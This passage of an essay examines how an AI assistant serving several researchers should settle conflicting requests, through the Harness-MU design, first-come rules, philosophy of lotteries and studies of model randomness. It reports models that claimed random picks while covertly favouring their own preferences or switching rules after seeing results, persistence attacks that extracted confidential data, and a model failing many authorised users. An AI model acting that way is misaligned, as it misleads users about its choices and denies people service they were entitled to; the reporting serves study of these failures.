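### Moving the rule outside the model

Fan and colleagues concluded that software around the model should enforce rules about authority and access. Their system, Harness-MU, has four parts. A *gatekeeper*, written in ordinary code, records what each person may see. A *mediator*, which is a language model, receives everyone's authority levels as fixed facts and writes a plan. A separate *worker*, also a language model, then answers each person without seeing the others' conversations. A *compliance checker*, also ordinary code, examines the answers before anyone receives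 them.

The mediator must mark every user with the highest authority "follow". It marks a lower-ranked user "partial follow" if their request is compatible with the top users' requests, and "defer" if it isn't. In the example that Fan and colleagues give the mediator, a user with authority 10 wants a text to end with "Yours sincerely", and a user with authority 4 wants it to end with "Best regards". The text can't end both ways, so the mediator marks the second user "defer". A third user, who also has authority 4, wants at least three bullet points. The worker can include these because they don't affect the ending.

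This improved accuracy in conflicts from 87.0% to 97.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 30.9% to 78.1% for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano. Retries account for almost half of DeepSeek's gain but only about a seventh of GPT-4.1 nano's. The compliance checker runs the same kind of mechanical tests that the benchmark uses for grading, and it sends failed answers back for revision. Few real requests come with an automatic test of whether the agent has fulfilled them, so the gains might be smaller in an office.

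Harness-MU has no rule for a conflict between two people at the top. Its formula requires an action to satisfy the core goals of *every* user with the highest authority before the system compares any weighted totals. If s is 1 when a person's goal is met and 0 when it isn't, the requirement for Ana and Ben is:

s(Ana) × s(Ben) = 1

Running Ana's analysis gives 1 × 0 = 0, running Ben's gives 0 × 1 = 0, and leaving the machine idle gives 0 × 0 = 0. No action is allowed, whereas the weighted sum on its own had two best actions. Fan and colleagues designed the system to reject anything that breaks a hard constraint. This is sensible for secrets, because withholding an answer keeps them safe, but for promises it has the same defect as OpenAI's default to inaction.

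The mediator's instructions could produce a different mistake. It would mark both Ana and Ben "follow" because both have the highest authority. Each would then have a worker that must address only its own user and mention nobody else. Both workers might confirm results by 17:00 without seeing each other's messages. Fan and colleagues tested written answers, which can be separate for each person. An agent that controls a single machine would need an extra rule for users with equal authority, and the mediator would be a natural place for it.

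### First come, first served

Order of arrival is the most familiar candidate for that extra rule. The assistant can quickly read it from a log, and nobody has to argue that their work matters more. If Ben suspects favouritism, he can check the times himself.

The rule works best if people know about it when they book. Suppose Ana books at 09:00 and Ben at 09:20, and both see on the booking page that earlier bookings have priority after an outage. Ben then knows he is second in line, and he can look for another machine in the morning or accept the risk. If both researchers have accepted the rule, the outage doesn't create a tie.

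Without an announcement, the twenty minutes between the two bookings matter much less. There was enough time for both in the morning, and the assistant promised Ben results by 17:00, not just whatever time was left after Ana's work. A promise doesn't carry more weight just because it is older. Order of arrival can still be a reasonable way to choose, but it needs a different justification.

One justification is that arrival works as a natural lottery. If Ana and Ben each send a request at some random moment between 09:00 and 10:00, each has a one-in-two chance of being first, and neither has done anything to deserve it or rig it. The argument depends on both having the same opportunity. Now let Ben start work half an hour later, so that his request arrives at a random moment between 09:30 and 10:30. To beat Ana, he has to write before 10:00, which happens half the time. She has to write after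 09:30, which also happens half the time. Even then he comes first in only half of the cases:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

A thirty-minute difference in working hours has cut Ben's chances from one in two to one in eight. An artificial lottery, such as a coin toss at 13:30, would give him one in two whatever his shift. The hospital patient who lives further away has the same complaint, and software can make it worse. If Ana has her own AI agent, it can send her request the moment bookings open. Ben will then never be first again unless he gets one too, so the rule rewards whoever has the faster software.

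The laboratory could reduce the advantage of speed by treating all requests that arrive before 11:00 as simultaneous. That is fairer to Ben, but it leaves the two researchers tied again. A laboratory that ignores larger differences in arrival time can generally break fewer ties by order of arrival.

The assistant should also judge order of arrival by the time the booking system recorded, not by a message's position in its input, since the software might list messages alphabetically by name.

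### How principals can exploit the rules

Once Ana and Ben know the rule, they can change their behaviour to suit it. Every rule rewards a different tactic:

| Rule | How Ben could get ahead | What would limit him |
|---|---|---|
| Latest instruction wins | Repeat his request just before the assistant acts | Letting messages replace only the sender's own |
| First come, first served | Book every day, before he knows whether he needs the machine | A cap on bookings per person |
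| Larger reported loss wins | Exaggerate his loss | Evidence, or a cost for claiming urgency |
| Most requests completed | Split one analysis into three short requests | Counting people instead of requests |
| Alphabetical order | He can't | No limit needed, but he always loses |

Alphabetical order is the hardest rule to manipulate because it ignores everything Ben does, but it is unfair to him for the same reason. Taking turns would correct the imbalance if the assistant could remember who lost last time.

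Exaggeration does the most damage, because it can make unequal losses look like ties. Suppose the assistant serves whoever reports the larger loss, and each researcher would really lose £500. Ben reports £600 and wins. The next time, Ana reports £700. If the form accepts nothing above £1,000, both will soon report £1,000 every time, and the assistant will be back to a tie. When a colleague really does stand to lose £1,000, the assistant will be unable to tell her honest report from the exaggerated ones.

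In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied a robot that has to learn what several people want and then act for all of them. They pointed out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply to such a robot. The best known of these theorems covers rules that use people's rankings, without chance, to choose a single outcome. If three or more outcomes are possible, either one person always gets their way or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

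Fickinger and colleagues looked for a way to make honesty more attractive. In their game, people first choose among options with different payoffs. A robot infers from these choices what each person values, then acts to maximise the total value for the group. Anyone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose options that are worse for themselves in the first stage, which reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't always prevent it. A laboratory could copy the idea by giving each researcher three "urgent" requests a month. If Ben uses one for a routine slide, he won't have it when his grant is due.

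More recent experiments with language models suggest that persistence can work even against an explicit rule. In the access task of Muses-Bench, users without permission kept asking for confidential information, and in some versions they falsely claimed to be authorised or put pressure on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 protected the information almost perfectly in the first round, scoring 99.7, but its score fell to 91.1 by the tenth. In a similar comparison, GPT-5.2 gave nothing away, but at the end it was still failing to serve about 39% of the users who had permission. An assistant that learns to distrust every claim of urgency might likewise refuse a doctor who urgently needs a patient's results.

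Harness-MU takes permissions from the organisation's records instead of the conversation, so that users can't gain access through persuasion. In Fan and colleagues' access tests with four models, none of the protected text reached anyone without permission. The same approach would protect rules based on rank or time of booking, since the laboratory can keep a record of both. It works less well for urgency, because Ben may be the only person who knows how much he would lose without his results.

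## Why and when to draw lots between equal claims

Every fixed rule for ties favours somebody, such as the person whose name comes first in the alphabet. If the assistant tosses a coin at 13:30, Ana and Ben have the same chance, and neither can improve it by writing again. German criminal law allows a doctor with too few ventilators to draw lots but doesn't require it. Many philosophers go further and argue that fairness requires a draw whenever equal claims compete for something indivisible. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning calls this the Lottery Requirement. He finds none of the main arguments for it convincing, but he doesn't object to people choosing to toss a coin.

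### Treating equal claims equally

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness really does require random selection, and thought that utilitarianism could not give an adequate answer. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out the theory that Broome developed instead. Its case for lotteries has five steps:

1. Fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction.
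2. When a good is indivisible, the only way to satisfy equal claims equally is to give it to nobody.
3. Wasting the good is usually worse than the unfairness of giving it to one person.
4. An equal chance treats the claimants equally in one respect, even though only one of them gets the good.
5. So a draw is fairer than simply handing the good to one of them.

On this view, leaving the machine idle would be perfectly fair to Ana and Ben, running Ana's analysis without a draw would be unfair, and tossing a coin would fall in between.

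Many people reject the theory at the second step. Brad Hooker imagines a debtor who owes money to two people and burns it instead of repaying either. It sounds odd to call that fair. Broome answers that claims require us both to satisfy them and to satisfy them proportionally, but that only the second requirement is a matter of fairness. The debtor therefore wrongs both creditors without treating either unfairly. Piller supports this with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, whom police beat during the 1968 protests at Columbia University. Morgenbesser reportedly said the beating was unjust but not unfair, because the police had beaten everyone.

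*Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims* (Vong 2015) assumes instead that fairness is partly absolute, so giving everyone no chance is less fair than giving everyone certainty. For the assistant, the dispute is mostly about the word "fair", because it should not leave the machine idle on either view. Broome's version explains some rivalries better. Piller describes siblings who would rather give up a family outing than toss a coin and risk the other winning. If Ana and Ben were competing for the same job, they might feel the same way about the machine. They could then both waive their claims, and the assistant could leave the machine idle.

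Broome would also draw lots when claims are almost equal. If two people are equally needy, each should have a 50% chance, and he finds it implausible that someone very slightly less needy should have none. If Ana would lose £505 and Ben £500, chances proportional to their losses would be about 50.2% and 49.8%. Hooker replies with the example of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. If the life matters a thousand times more, Hooker argues, it would be absurd to hold a draw that gave the finger one chance in a thousand.

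Piller thinks Broome can agree. A weighted draw avoids the unfairness of ignoring the weaker claim but risks the unfairness of satisfying it instead of the stronger one. Ignoring the weaker claim seems worse when the claims stand at 51 to 49, but at 90 to 10 the risk seems worse, and the stronger claim should be satisfied without a draw. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, rejects this weighing because he thinks a fair outcome always takes priority over fair chances. For him, the chances matter only when the possible outcomes are equally fair. They matter in a true tie, because serving Ana is exactly as fair as serving Ben.

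Another reason for an assistant to toss a coin when claims are very close is that it can rarely estimate a loss to within one per cent, so the £5 difference may well be an error. But the laboratory would need to specify how close the claims must be, or the assistant could use the coin to avoid difficult comparisons.

### Is a chance worth anything?

The fourth step needs an explanation of why equal chances count as equal treatment. Ben Saunders, whom Henning quotes, argues that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, because almost everyone prefers having a chance to having none. So when we can't give Ana and Ben equal shares of the machine, we can give them equal chances of it instead. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager similarly describe a lottery as dividing an indivisible good into equal probabilities.

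Drawing lots is a strange sort of division, as Piller observes. Once Ana and Ben have split a cake, there is none left to hand out, but after they split the machine into two half-chances, one of them still gets the whole machine and the other has no analysis at 17:00.

Henning argues that people can prefer having something even when it isn't a benefit in itself. Suppose several hungry people want the only can of food, and each gets a can opener before the can is awarded. Under this procedure, each has good reason to want an opener. But nobody is better off than if the winner had received the can and an opener together, and offering the losers their openers as a consolation would be a cruel joke.

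He makes the same point about chances by comparing two ways of choosing between you and another castaway. A rescuer will either toss a fair coin or save the person whose name is already on a slip of paper, and you don't know whose name it is. Either way, your chance of rescue is 50%. If the coin's 50% chance were an additional benefit, you should be willing to pay for the toss, or to prefer it to a slip that you thought slightly more likely to bear your name. Someone who only wanted to survive would do neither. The chance matters because it affects how likely you are to get the good, so treating it as a separate benefit counts it twice.

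Eyal argues more broadly in *Against Fair Chances* that fairness does not apply directly to prospects or risks, and that equal prospects have no value in themselves.

Broome called an equal chance a "surrogate satisfaction". Piller says that Henning and Stone misread this as meaning that the chance substitutes for the good. On Piller's reading, the draw partly satisfies the requirement of *fairness*, but Ben's claim to the analysis remains wholly unmet if he loses. This reading defends Broome's view but not Saunders's, and Broome must still explain why equal chances matter and equal can openers don't. Otsuka (2023) suggests an answer in *Determinism and the value and fairness of lotteries*. A lottery gives people equal amounts of something that it is rational for them to value equally, and the process materially affects what they end up with, whereas handing out can openers doesn't affect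 who eats.

### Keeping bad reasons out

Peter Stone's argument for drawing lots holds even if a chance is worth nothing. In a tie, no good reason favours either claimant, so any reason that settled the choice would be a bad one, such as finding Ana more polite. A draw settles the choice without reasons, which keeps the bad ones out. Stone calls this the "sanitizing" effect of lotteries, a term he takes from Kornhauser and Sager.

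Henning accepts that a draw does this but denies that only a draw can. In 1977, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser distinguished *choosing*, taking an option because a reason favours it, from *picking*, taking one when no reason does. People pick all the time, as when a shopper takes one of twenty identical tins of soup without believing that it is the best. Without this ability, we would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. Something must prompt the shopper to reach for a particular tin, perhaps its position on the shelf, but that prompt is not a reason for taking it.

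Picking need not give people equal chances. Kornhauser and Sager describe a rescuer who doesn't know two people's birthdays, rolls a 365-sided die to select a date and saves whoever has the next birthday. If Ana was born on 1 March and Ben on 8 March, Ben is saved only if the die selects a date from 2 to 8 March, so his chance is about 2% and hers is about 98%. Yet the rescuer has not acted on a bad reason. Henning imagines a rescuer who, psychologists discover, picks the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100. Henning sees nothing wrong with this, because the rescuer doesn't think people in bright shirts deserve to live more than others.

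A defender of lotteries can answer that people who think they are merely picking may be acting on a prejudice. Henning replies that prejudice also affects the earlier judgment of whether the claims are equal, so a sexist rescuer will probably misjudge the woman's claim. If the mere possibility of hidden bias were enough to require a draw, it would also undermine our judgments about whose claim is stronger, and we would have to draw lots for everything.

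This reply is too hasty, at least for software. The assistant can show which deadlines and losses it compared before declaring a tie, and somebody else can check them, but it has nothing comparable to show for picking one of the tied claims. We can reasonably trust it to read two deadlines correctly while doubting that it can pick between two names without favouring the first. Drawing lots prevents bias in the pick, even if the assistant could still be biased in declaring the tie.

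### Fresh draws or taking turns

Henning defends picking mainly for private individuals. He accepts that public institutions may have to show that their choices are impartial, and we judge them partly by the long-run effects of their rules. A widely used assistant resembles an institution in this respect. If it tends to favour an irrelevant feature, such as a bright shirt or some equivalent in text, the same people lose in every laboratory that uses it.

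But he doesn't think that institutions should toss a coin each time. If an agency must repeatedly choose between a man and a woman with equal claims, separate tosses could favour men heavily just by luck. Instead, the agency could write a sequence that alternates between women and men, write its reverse, and toss a coin once to decide which to follow. Everyone would have an equal chance, and the totals would be even. Henning adds that the single toss matters little, because neither sequence favours either sex, so a binding quota would do just as well.

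The laboratory could adapt the idea. Suppose Ana and Ben tie ten times a year. If a coin toss settled each tie, they would win five each in only about a quarter of years, and one of them would win at least eight in about one year in nine. If they took turns, with a toss to decide who went first, they would win five each every year.

Taking turns has problems too. If Ben knows that he will win the next tie, he can safely book the machine on a busy day, while Ana has to avoid that day. One of them may also use up a turn on a routine slide and then lose when a grant is at stake. Two people who will never compete again cannot take turns at all. A draw is therefore better for a single tie, while turns suit people who compete often and have similar amounts to lose.

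### Agreeing to a draw

Henning considers one more argument for lotteries, based on agreement. Suppose two people have equal claims to use a car this afternoon, and they agree to toss a coin for it. The loser no longer has an equal claim, and would break the agreement by taking the car. The toss has this effect only because both people agreed to it, so neither could have won the right to the car by tossing a coin without the other's consent.

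A rescuer usually can't ask two castaways whether they agree to a draw, so defenders of lotteries have to argue that the castaways *ought* to agree. Henning finds this circular if the reason is that draws are fair, since the argument is supposed to prove that. Each castaway might instead agree for fear of getting worse odds otherwise, but if saving someone without a draw is wrong, as the Lottery Requirement implies, they would be agreeing under duress, to avoid being wronged.

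The assistant *can* ask Ana and Ben at 13:30 to agree to a coin toss, or the booking page could state in advance that a toss will settle ties after an outage. The loser would then have given up their claim to the machine that afternoon, so the assistant would not be leaving that claim unmet. Prior agreement is probably the most secure basis for a draw between them, because it works whether Broome or Henning is right about fairness. If there is no time to ask, the assistant may still toss a coin, but it can't tell the loser that they accepted the result beforehand.

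Henning acknowledges that even without an agreement, a draw is quick, prevents long arguments and relieves the person who would otherwise have to decide. He also feels that a loser has a legitimate complaint if there was no draw, though he does not trust the feeling. Hearing that somebody took care to give you the same chance is more comforting than hearing that they served the other person for no particular reason.

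### One claimant against two

Lotteries become much more controversial when one side has more people. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (Lawlor 2006) describes a case in which one man, David, needs all of the drug, while five strangers need only a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, we should save the five. Taurek finds it hard to understand why five deaths should be a greater loss than one, when each of the six people stands to lose only their own life. He says he would toss a coin to decide between David and the five.

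Henning points out that Taurek can't have thought everyone *must* toss a coin in such cases. Taurek thought it permissible to give the drug to David simply because one knows and likes him, which would be wrong if there were a duty to draw lots. Many philosophers have nonetheless reported that he believed in such a duty, and *What Would Taurek Do?* (Doggett 2014) collects examples.

*Saving People and Flipping Coins* (Bradley, 2009) uses the smallest version, with two people on one side and one on the other. In the laboratory, suppose the assistant has made Chloe the same promise it made Ana and Ben. Chloe and Ben need the same analysis, so one three-hour run would serve them both. The assistant could serve either Ana or Ben and Chloe together.

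| Method | Ana's chance | Ben's and Chloe's chance | Average number served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lottery between the two runs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Lottery weighted by numbers | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Serve the greater number | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the weighted lottery, the assistant puts all three names in a hat, draws one and starts the run that serves that person. Each name has a one-in-three chance of being drawn, but Ben has a two-in-three chance of being served because he also benefits if the assistant draws Chloe's name.

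Taurek prefers to toss a coin, and some of his followers consider it a duty. Saunders has defended weighted lotteries. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka write in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries* (2024) that the proposals of Jens Timmermann, Vong and Frances Kamm all give the same chances when nobody belongs to more than one group. Broome would save five people over one. He thinks a coin toss would be fairer, but too many people would die on average.

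Whether this is still a tie depends on whether claims add up. Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that the extra person breaks the tie. Ana's claim balances Ben's exactly, so if the assistant tosses a coin anyway, it does what it would have done if Chloe had not asked, and she can object that her claim made no difference. This is a good argument against the coin toss but a weaker one against the weighted lottery, where Chloe's claim raises the chance of her run from one in two to two in three.

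The weighted lottery has a different problem, which Tank and colleagues illustrate with 1,500 people in danger. A rescuer can save either one group of 500 or any one of 500 separate pairs. Two-thirds of the people belong to pairs, so two times out of three the rescuer will save two people when she could have saved 500. Tank and colleagues suggest measuring such losses by dividing the average number saved by the largest number the rescuer could save. The result here is about 34%, compared with 83% for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Tank and colleagues see the loss as a matter of degree, to be weighed against the fairness of giving every claimant an equal influence on the draw.

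Taurek's argument from David gives the assistant little reason to ignore the numbers. Taurek reasoned that if liking David is enough to justify saving him, there can't have been a duty to save the five. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) examines a similar argument, that because a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, we may save his arm too. Parfit asks whether anything distinguishes the man's position from ours, and an obvious candidate is that the arm is his. People may have some freedom to favour themselves and their friends, but an assistant that works for three researchers has no such excuse for preferring Ana.

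The assistant should therefore run the analysis that serves Ben and Chloe. Doing so keeps two of its three promises, so the conflict isn't a tie unless Taurek is right that claims don't add up. Henning notes that accepting Taurek's view has an awkward consequence, because without a duty to save the greater number or hold a lottery, a rescuer could simply pick the smaller group.

### Claimants who arrive after the draw

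A draw can also become out of date before anyone acts on it. In a case that Vong calls Stormy Seas, sailors A and B fall overboard, and the ship has one lifebuoy. The captain holds a fair draw and B wins. Before she can throw the buoy, C and D fall in as well. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, compares three responses:

| | New draw among B, C and D | New draw among all four | Weighted draw among B, C and D |
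|---|---|---|---|
| B's chance in the second draw | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Overall chance for A and for B | 1/6 each | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| Overall chance for C and for D | 1/3 each | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |

The first column follows from Broome's original theory, on which A has already had his chance. B must win twice, so his overall chance is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and A's was the same before the first draw. C and D need to win only once, and Vong objects that this gives each of them twice the chance of A or B merely because they fell in later.

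Vong would cancel the first result and draw again. He separates a claim to a fair procedure from a claim to the benefit itself. A draw can satisfy the claim to a fair procedure, but A still needs saving and so belongs in the new draw. Broome replied that this is unfair to B because it discards B's win. If people kept falling in, B could win draw after draw, then lose the last one and drown.

Vong defends his view with a case in which B wins a defective buoy, which would save him but cause him a lot of stress. The captain then finds a good one, throws it to B and throws the defective one to A. It would be absurd for B to complain that he didn't get the buoy he had won, so Vong concludes that winning a draw gives B no special claim in a later one. Le Blevennec reverses the case. If B won the good buoy and the captain threw him the defective one, B could reasonably ask why A got the buoy he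 had won. In Vong's version, B probably keeps quiet because he got a better buoy than he was entitled to. Le Blevennec's view implies that B has a trivial complaint even if the two buoys differ only in colour, and she accepts this.

She prefers the weighted draw in the last column, which Broome suggested to Vong. The winner takes over the chances that the earlier losers would have had. If *m* people have already taken part and *k* newcomers arrive, the chances in the next draw are:

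previous winner: m/(m + k)

each newcomer: 1/(m + k)

In Stormy Seas, that gives B 2/4 and the newcomers 1/4 each. If B wins again and a fifth sailor falls in, B gets 4/5 and the newcomer 1/5, so that everyone's overall chance is one in five. The loser of the first draw stays out of later draws. Lazenby's account partly supports this, since he thinks a person who has had a chance has already received something, even if they lost.

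The weighted draw is also harder to exploit. Vong's rule gives a loser another chance whenever a newcomer appears, so Ana would have a reason to find one, but she would gain nothing by doing so under the weighted rule. Suppose Ben wins the toss at 13:30. At 13:40, before his run has started, a second machine breaks down, which was due to finish an equally important job for Dana by 17:00. In the new draw, Ben should have two chances in three and Dana one. The assistant could avoid most such complications by starting the winner's run straight after the toss. Ben would then already have the machine, and an equal claim would not be enough to take it from him.

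### Whether the loser could really have won

A coin toss seems different from looking up a fact that nobody happens to know. Spiekermann (2021) argues that losers are owed more than equal odds beforehand. It should also be true that they could easily have won. In one of his examples, two fifty-year-olds compete for some good, and an official decides by comparing their old numbers from the lotteries that once allocated places on popular Dutch degree courses. Neither remembers the numbers, so each thinks the odds are even. But to have won, the loser would have needed a different number thirty years ago, and might then have studied in another city and led a different life. With a coin toss, the same person could have won if the coin had turned over once more.

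Physics may make this distinction less clear. In *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, Otsuka (2017) thinks that the result of a coin toss is almost certainly settled in advance. If so, the 50% chance is *epistemic*, meaning that it reflects only our ignorance, and the *objective* chance of heads is either 0 or 1. He argues that equal epistemic chances still make an allocation fairer. Spiekermann replies that even in a deterministic world, no human with the best possible instruments could predict a well-thrown coin, whereas anyone could look up an old lottery number.

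Their disagreement matters less to the assistant than it may seem, because both philosophers have reason to prefer a coin. Otsuka also says that *creating* ignorance to equalise people's chances would be self-defeating, because what it is rational to value depends on the best evidence available. So if the assistant has the staff list, it can't make a choice fairer by deciding that an even staff number wins and only then opening the file.

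People object to an uneven draw even if nobody rigged it. Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, recalls that Americans challenged the military draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970 because the birth dates came out in suspicious clusters. The organisers had apparently not mixed the lots properly. Stone's argument can't easily explain this complaint, since poor mixing that nobody knows about keeps bad reasons out of the decision just as well as thorough mixing.

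The choice between a fresh draw and an existing fact also matters more when ties recur. If the assistant settles ten ties between Ana and Ben by staff number, the same person loses all ten. If it tosses a coin each time, Ben's chance of losing all ten is one in 1,024.

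## Whether AI agents can choose at random

The case for a coin toss assumes that the assistant can choose at random. In experiments from 2026, most models did not choose evenly between options when told to pick at random, even though a language model writes by repeatedly sampling the next word from a range of possibilities. An assistant told by the laboratory to pick at random might therefore not choose Ana about half the time. A tool that supplies randomness helped a great deal, but only when the model used it properly.

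### Preferences behind a "random" choice

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) collected 100 leisure activities that a group of friends might consider for a weekend in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip. They asked each model to score every activity from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer) and averaged twenty answers. In separate conversations, they described friends who couldn't agree between two activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random, ignoring its preferences. They used 10,000 random pairings.

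A model that obeyed the instruction to choose at random would pick each activity in about half of its pairings, whatever score the model had given it. The correlation between scores and selection rates would be close to 0. If selection rates rose in step with scores, the correlation would approach 1. Betley and colleagues measured the correlation with no tools, with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and with a function that returned the result of a fair coin flip.

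| Model | No tools | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

None of the coin-flip figures differs reliably from zero. The reasoning setting controls how long a model deliberates before answering, and the Claude figures come from the second-highest setting. At the highest, neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 showed any bias. The −0.24 for Opus 4.8 isn't random either. The model tended to pick activities it had scored lower, perhaps because it was overcorrecting.

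A model should have been able to use the clock like a coin, by deciding that an even last digit means the first activity, then reading the time and reporting the result. GPT-5.5 read the clock in every response, but it often chose the rule only after seeing the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did the same when it had to choose between climbing Mount Baldy, which it had scored 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it had scored 20.5. It applied the usual even-or-odd rule when that rule selected the mountain and switched to a different rule when the usual one would have selected the nightclub, so it chose Mount Baldy both times.

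Suppose the assistant does this for Ana. It reads the clock and tries the rule that an even last digit means Ana. If the digit is odd, it turns to the digit before, which is a perfectly fair rule too. Ana's chance of winning is now:

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

A third rule in reserve would raise the chance of getting the preferred option to 7/8. The clock reading is random and each rule is fair on its own, but the assistant biases the result by choosing among the rules after seeing the reading. Tossing a coin again after an unwelcome result has the same effect. The coin-flip tool probably worked better because it has an obvious convention, heads for the first option and tails for the second, so the assistant has little room to change the rule.

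The scores might partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the friends rather than what it likes. Betley and colleagues collected those judgments separately and found that preferences usually predicted the choices better, but the two sets of scores were too similar to rule out the other explanation. Either way, the friends asked for a random choice and didn't get one. They would have found this hard to notice, because the models mostly told them the pick was random, sometimes after reasoning their way to a deliberate choice. If Ana is studying a vaccine and Ben is studying clicks on advertisements, an assistant with such leanings could repeatedly break ties in Ana's favour and tell Ben each time that the choice was random.

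### Models without a source of randomness

Models are also bad at imitating a coin when they have no obvious reason to prefer either side. *Bongard* (2026) tested eight chat models on 18 questions about fair chances, asking each model every question 40 times. Four of the models, including Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max, answered "heads" all 40 times. When asked to roll a ten-sided die, seven of the eight gave 7 in at least 95% of trials. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models produced nearly even coin tosses in one language but strongly favoured one side in another, so Ana's chances might depend on whether she and Ben write in English or Chinese. Asking a model whether it chose at random doesn't help, because most models in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) that explicitly claimed to be choosing at random still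 favoured one of the options.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models a task very similar to the assistant's. The prompt offered two letters and told the model to choose a named one with a stated probability and otherwise choose the other. When the probability was one half and the models could reason first, GPT-6 Luna chose the named letter 84% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it 63% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose it 51% of the time overall, but 35% when it came first in the list of options and 67% when it came second. An assistant with this bias could serve Ana and Ben equally often over a year while favouring whichever name came second in each conversation.

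The models did even worse when the probabilities were unequal. Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. In the weighted lottery, Ana should have one chance in three against Ben and Chloe, but with these models she would always or almost always lose.

Giving the models a tool that returned random numbers fixed most of this. Their average error across nine stated probabilities fell from between 15.5 and 18.7 percentage points to between 0.9 and 3.0, about what a perfect randomiser would get in so few trials.

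However, Foster also found that some models leave the tool unused when nobody tells them to randomise. He had them play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by not matching it, so a predictable player loses out. The prompt mentioned that random numbers were available if the model found them useful. When the prizes were symmetrical, Gemini drew a number for every decision, but when one prize was four times as large, it drew for only 38% of them. The same change reduced the open model Gemma 4's rate from 98% to 7%. Both models would have been harder to exploit if they had kept drawing. A laboratory that wants its assistant to use a lottery therefore has to do more than give it a way to draw random numbers.

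### Whether models choose a lottery when they can

Two studies of kidney allocation offered models a random option and got nearly opposite results.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) presented people and AI models with 14 pairs of patients competing for a single kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the pairs differed in only one of these, and five forced a trade-off, for example between a younger patient and one who drank less. In one version of the experiment, participants could flip a coin instead of choosing. People flipped the coin in most of the scenarios, but the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more often than the other models but much less often than people. Another version replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too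 similar" and "I need more information", and the models rarely chose those either.

They then trained four open models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. The models began to flip the coin fairly often, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to flip in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 mostly newer models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The options were to give a kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or "decide randomly". The patients were identical except that B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs in a way that can damage the kidneys. B had stopped after the diagnosis and had the same prospects after a transplant as A. Among people, 67.6% gave the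 kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B and the rest left it to chance. The models chose to decide randomly in 82.6% of trials.

In a related set of scenarios, the models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour almost exactly as people did, at 4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale. But they rated allocating the kidney on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 against people's 3.9. In a follow-up with five configurations, Hosseini and colleagues examined 279 cases in which the model had rated B highly responsible and still randomised. In 97% of them, the model first acknowledged B's responsibility in its written reasoning and then set it aside for the sake of fairness. One exception to the general pattern was Llama 4 Scout, which gave the kidney to A almost every time and never randomised.

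The wording of the third option explains little of the difference between the studies, even though "flip a coin" can sound flippant when a life is at stake. When Hosseini and colleagues tested two wordings on five of their models, the models chose the third option in 79.3% of trials when it read "decide randomly" and in 73.5% when it read "flip a coin". Hosseini and colleagues instead attribute the difference to how the patients were described. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that people commonly accept as relevant, such as age and dependents, and the models used those differences to choose. In the later study, the patients differed only in a way that the models refused to use, so the models chose a lottery.

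This is plausible, but two other things may have contributed. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, so newer training may explain some of the change. The format also mattered, since the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64% when Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a fresh conversation instead of a long session.

The later result is partly encouraging for the assistant, because current models seem to select a random choice when they identify no acceptable reason to prefer one person. But their standard for an acceptable reason differs from that of many of the people they serve. Suppose Ben's careless job on Monday had damaged the machine and helped to cause today's outage. Many of his colleagues would say that Ana should go first, while a model that reasoned like those in the study might toss a coin. It is up to the laboratory to decide whether fault weakens a claim,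 preferably before an outage. Also, "decide randomly" was only an answer on a form, and no model in the study had to carry it out. A model that chose this option and then named a patient itself would bring back all the biases described above.

### Agents that represent only one side

The assistant works for both Ana and Ben, so it should have no stake in who wins. An agent that works for only one of them may have one, and *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) shows what can then happen to a proposal to draw lots.

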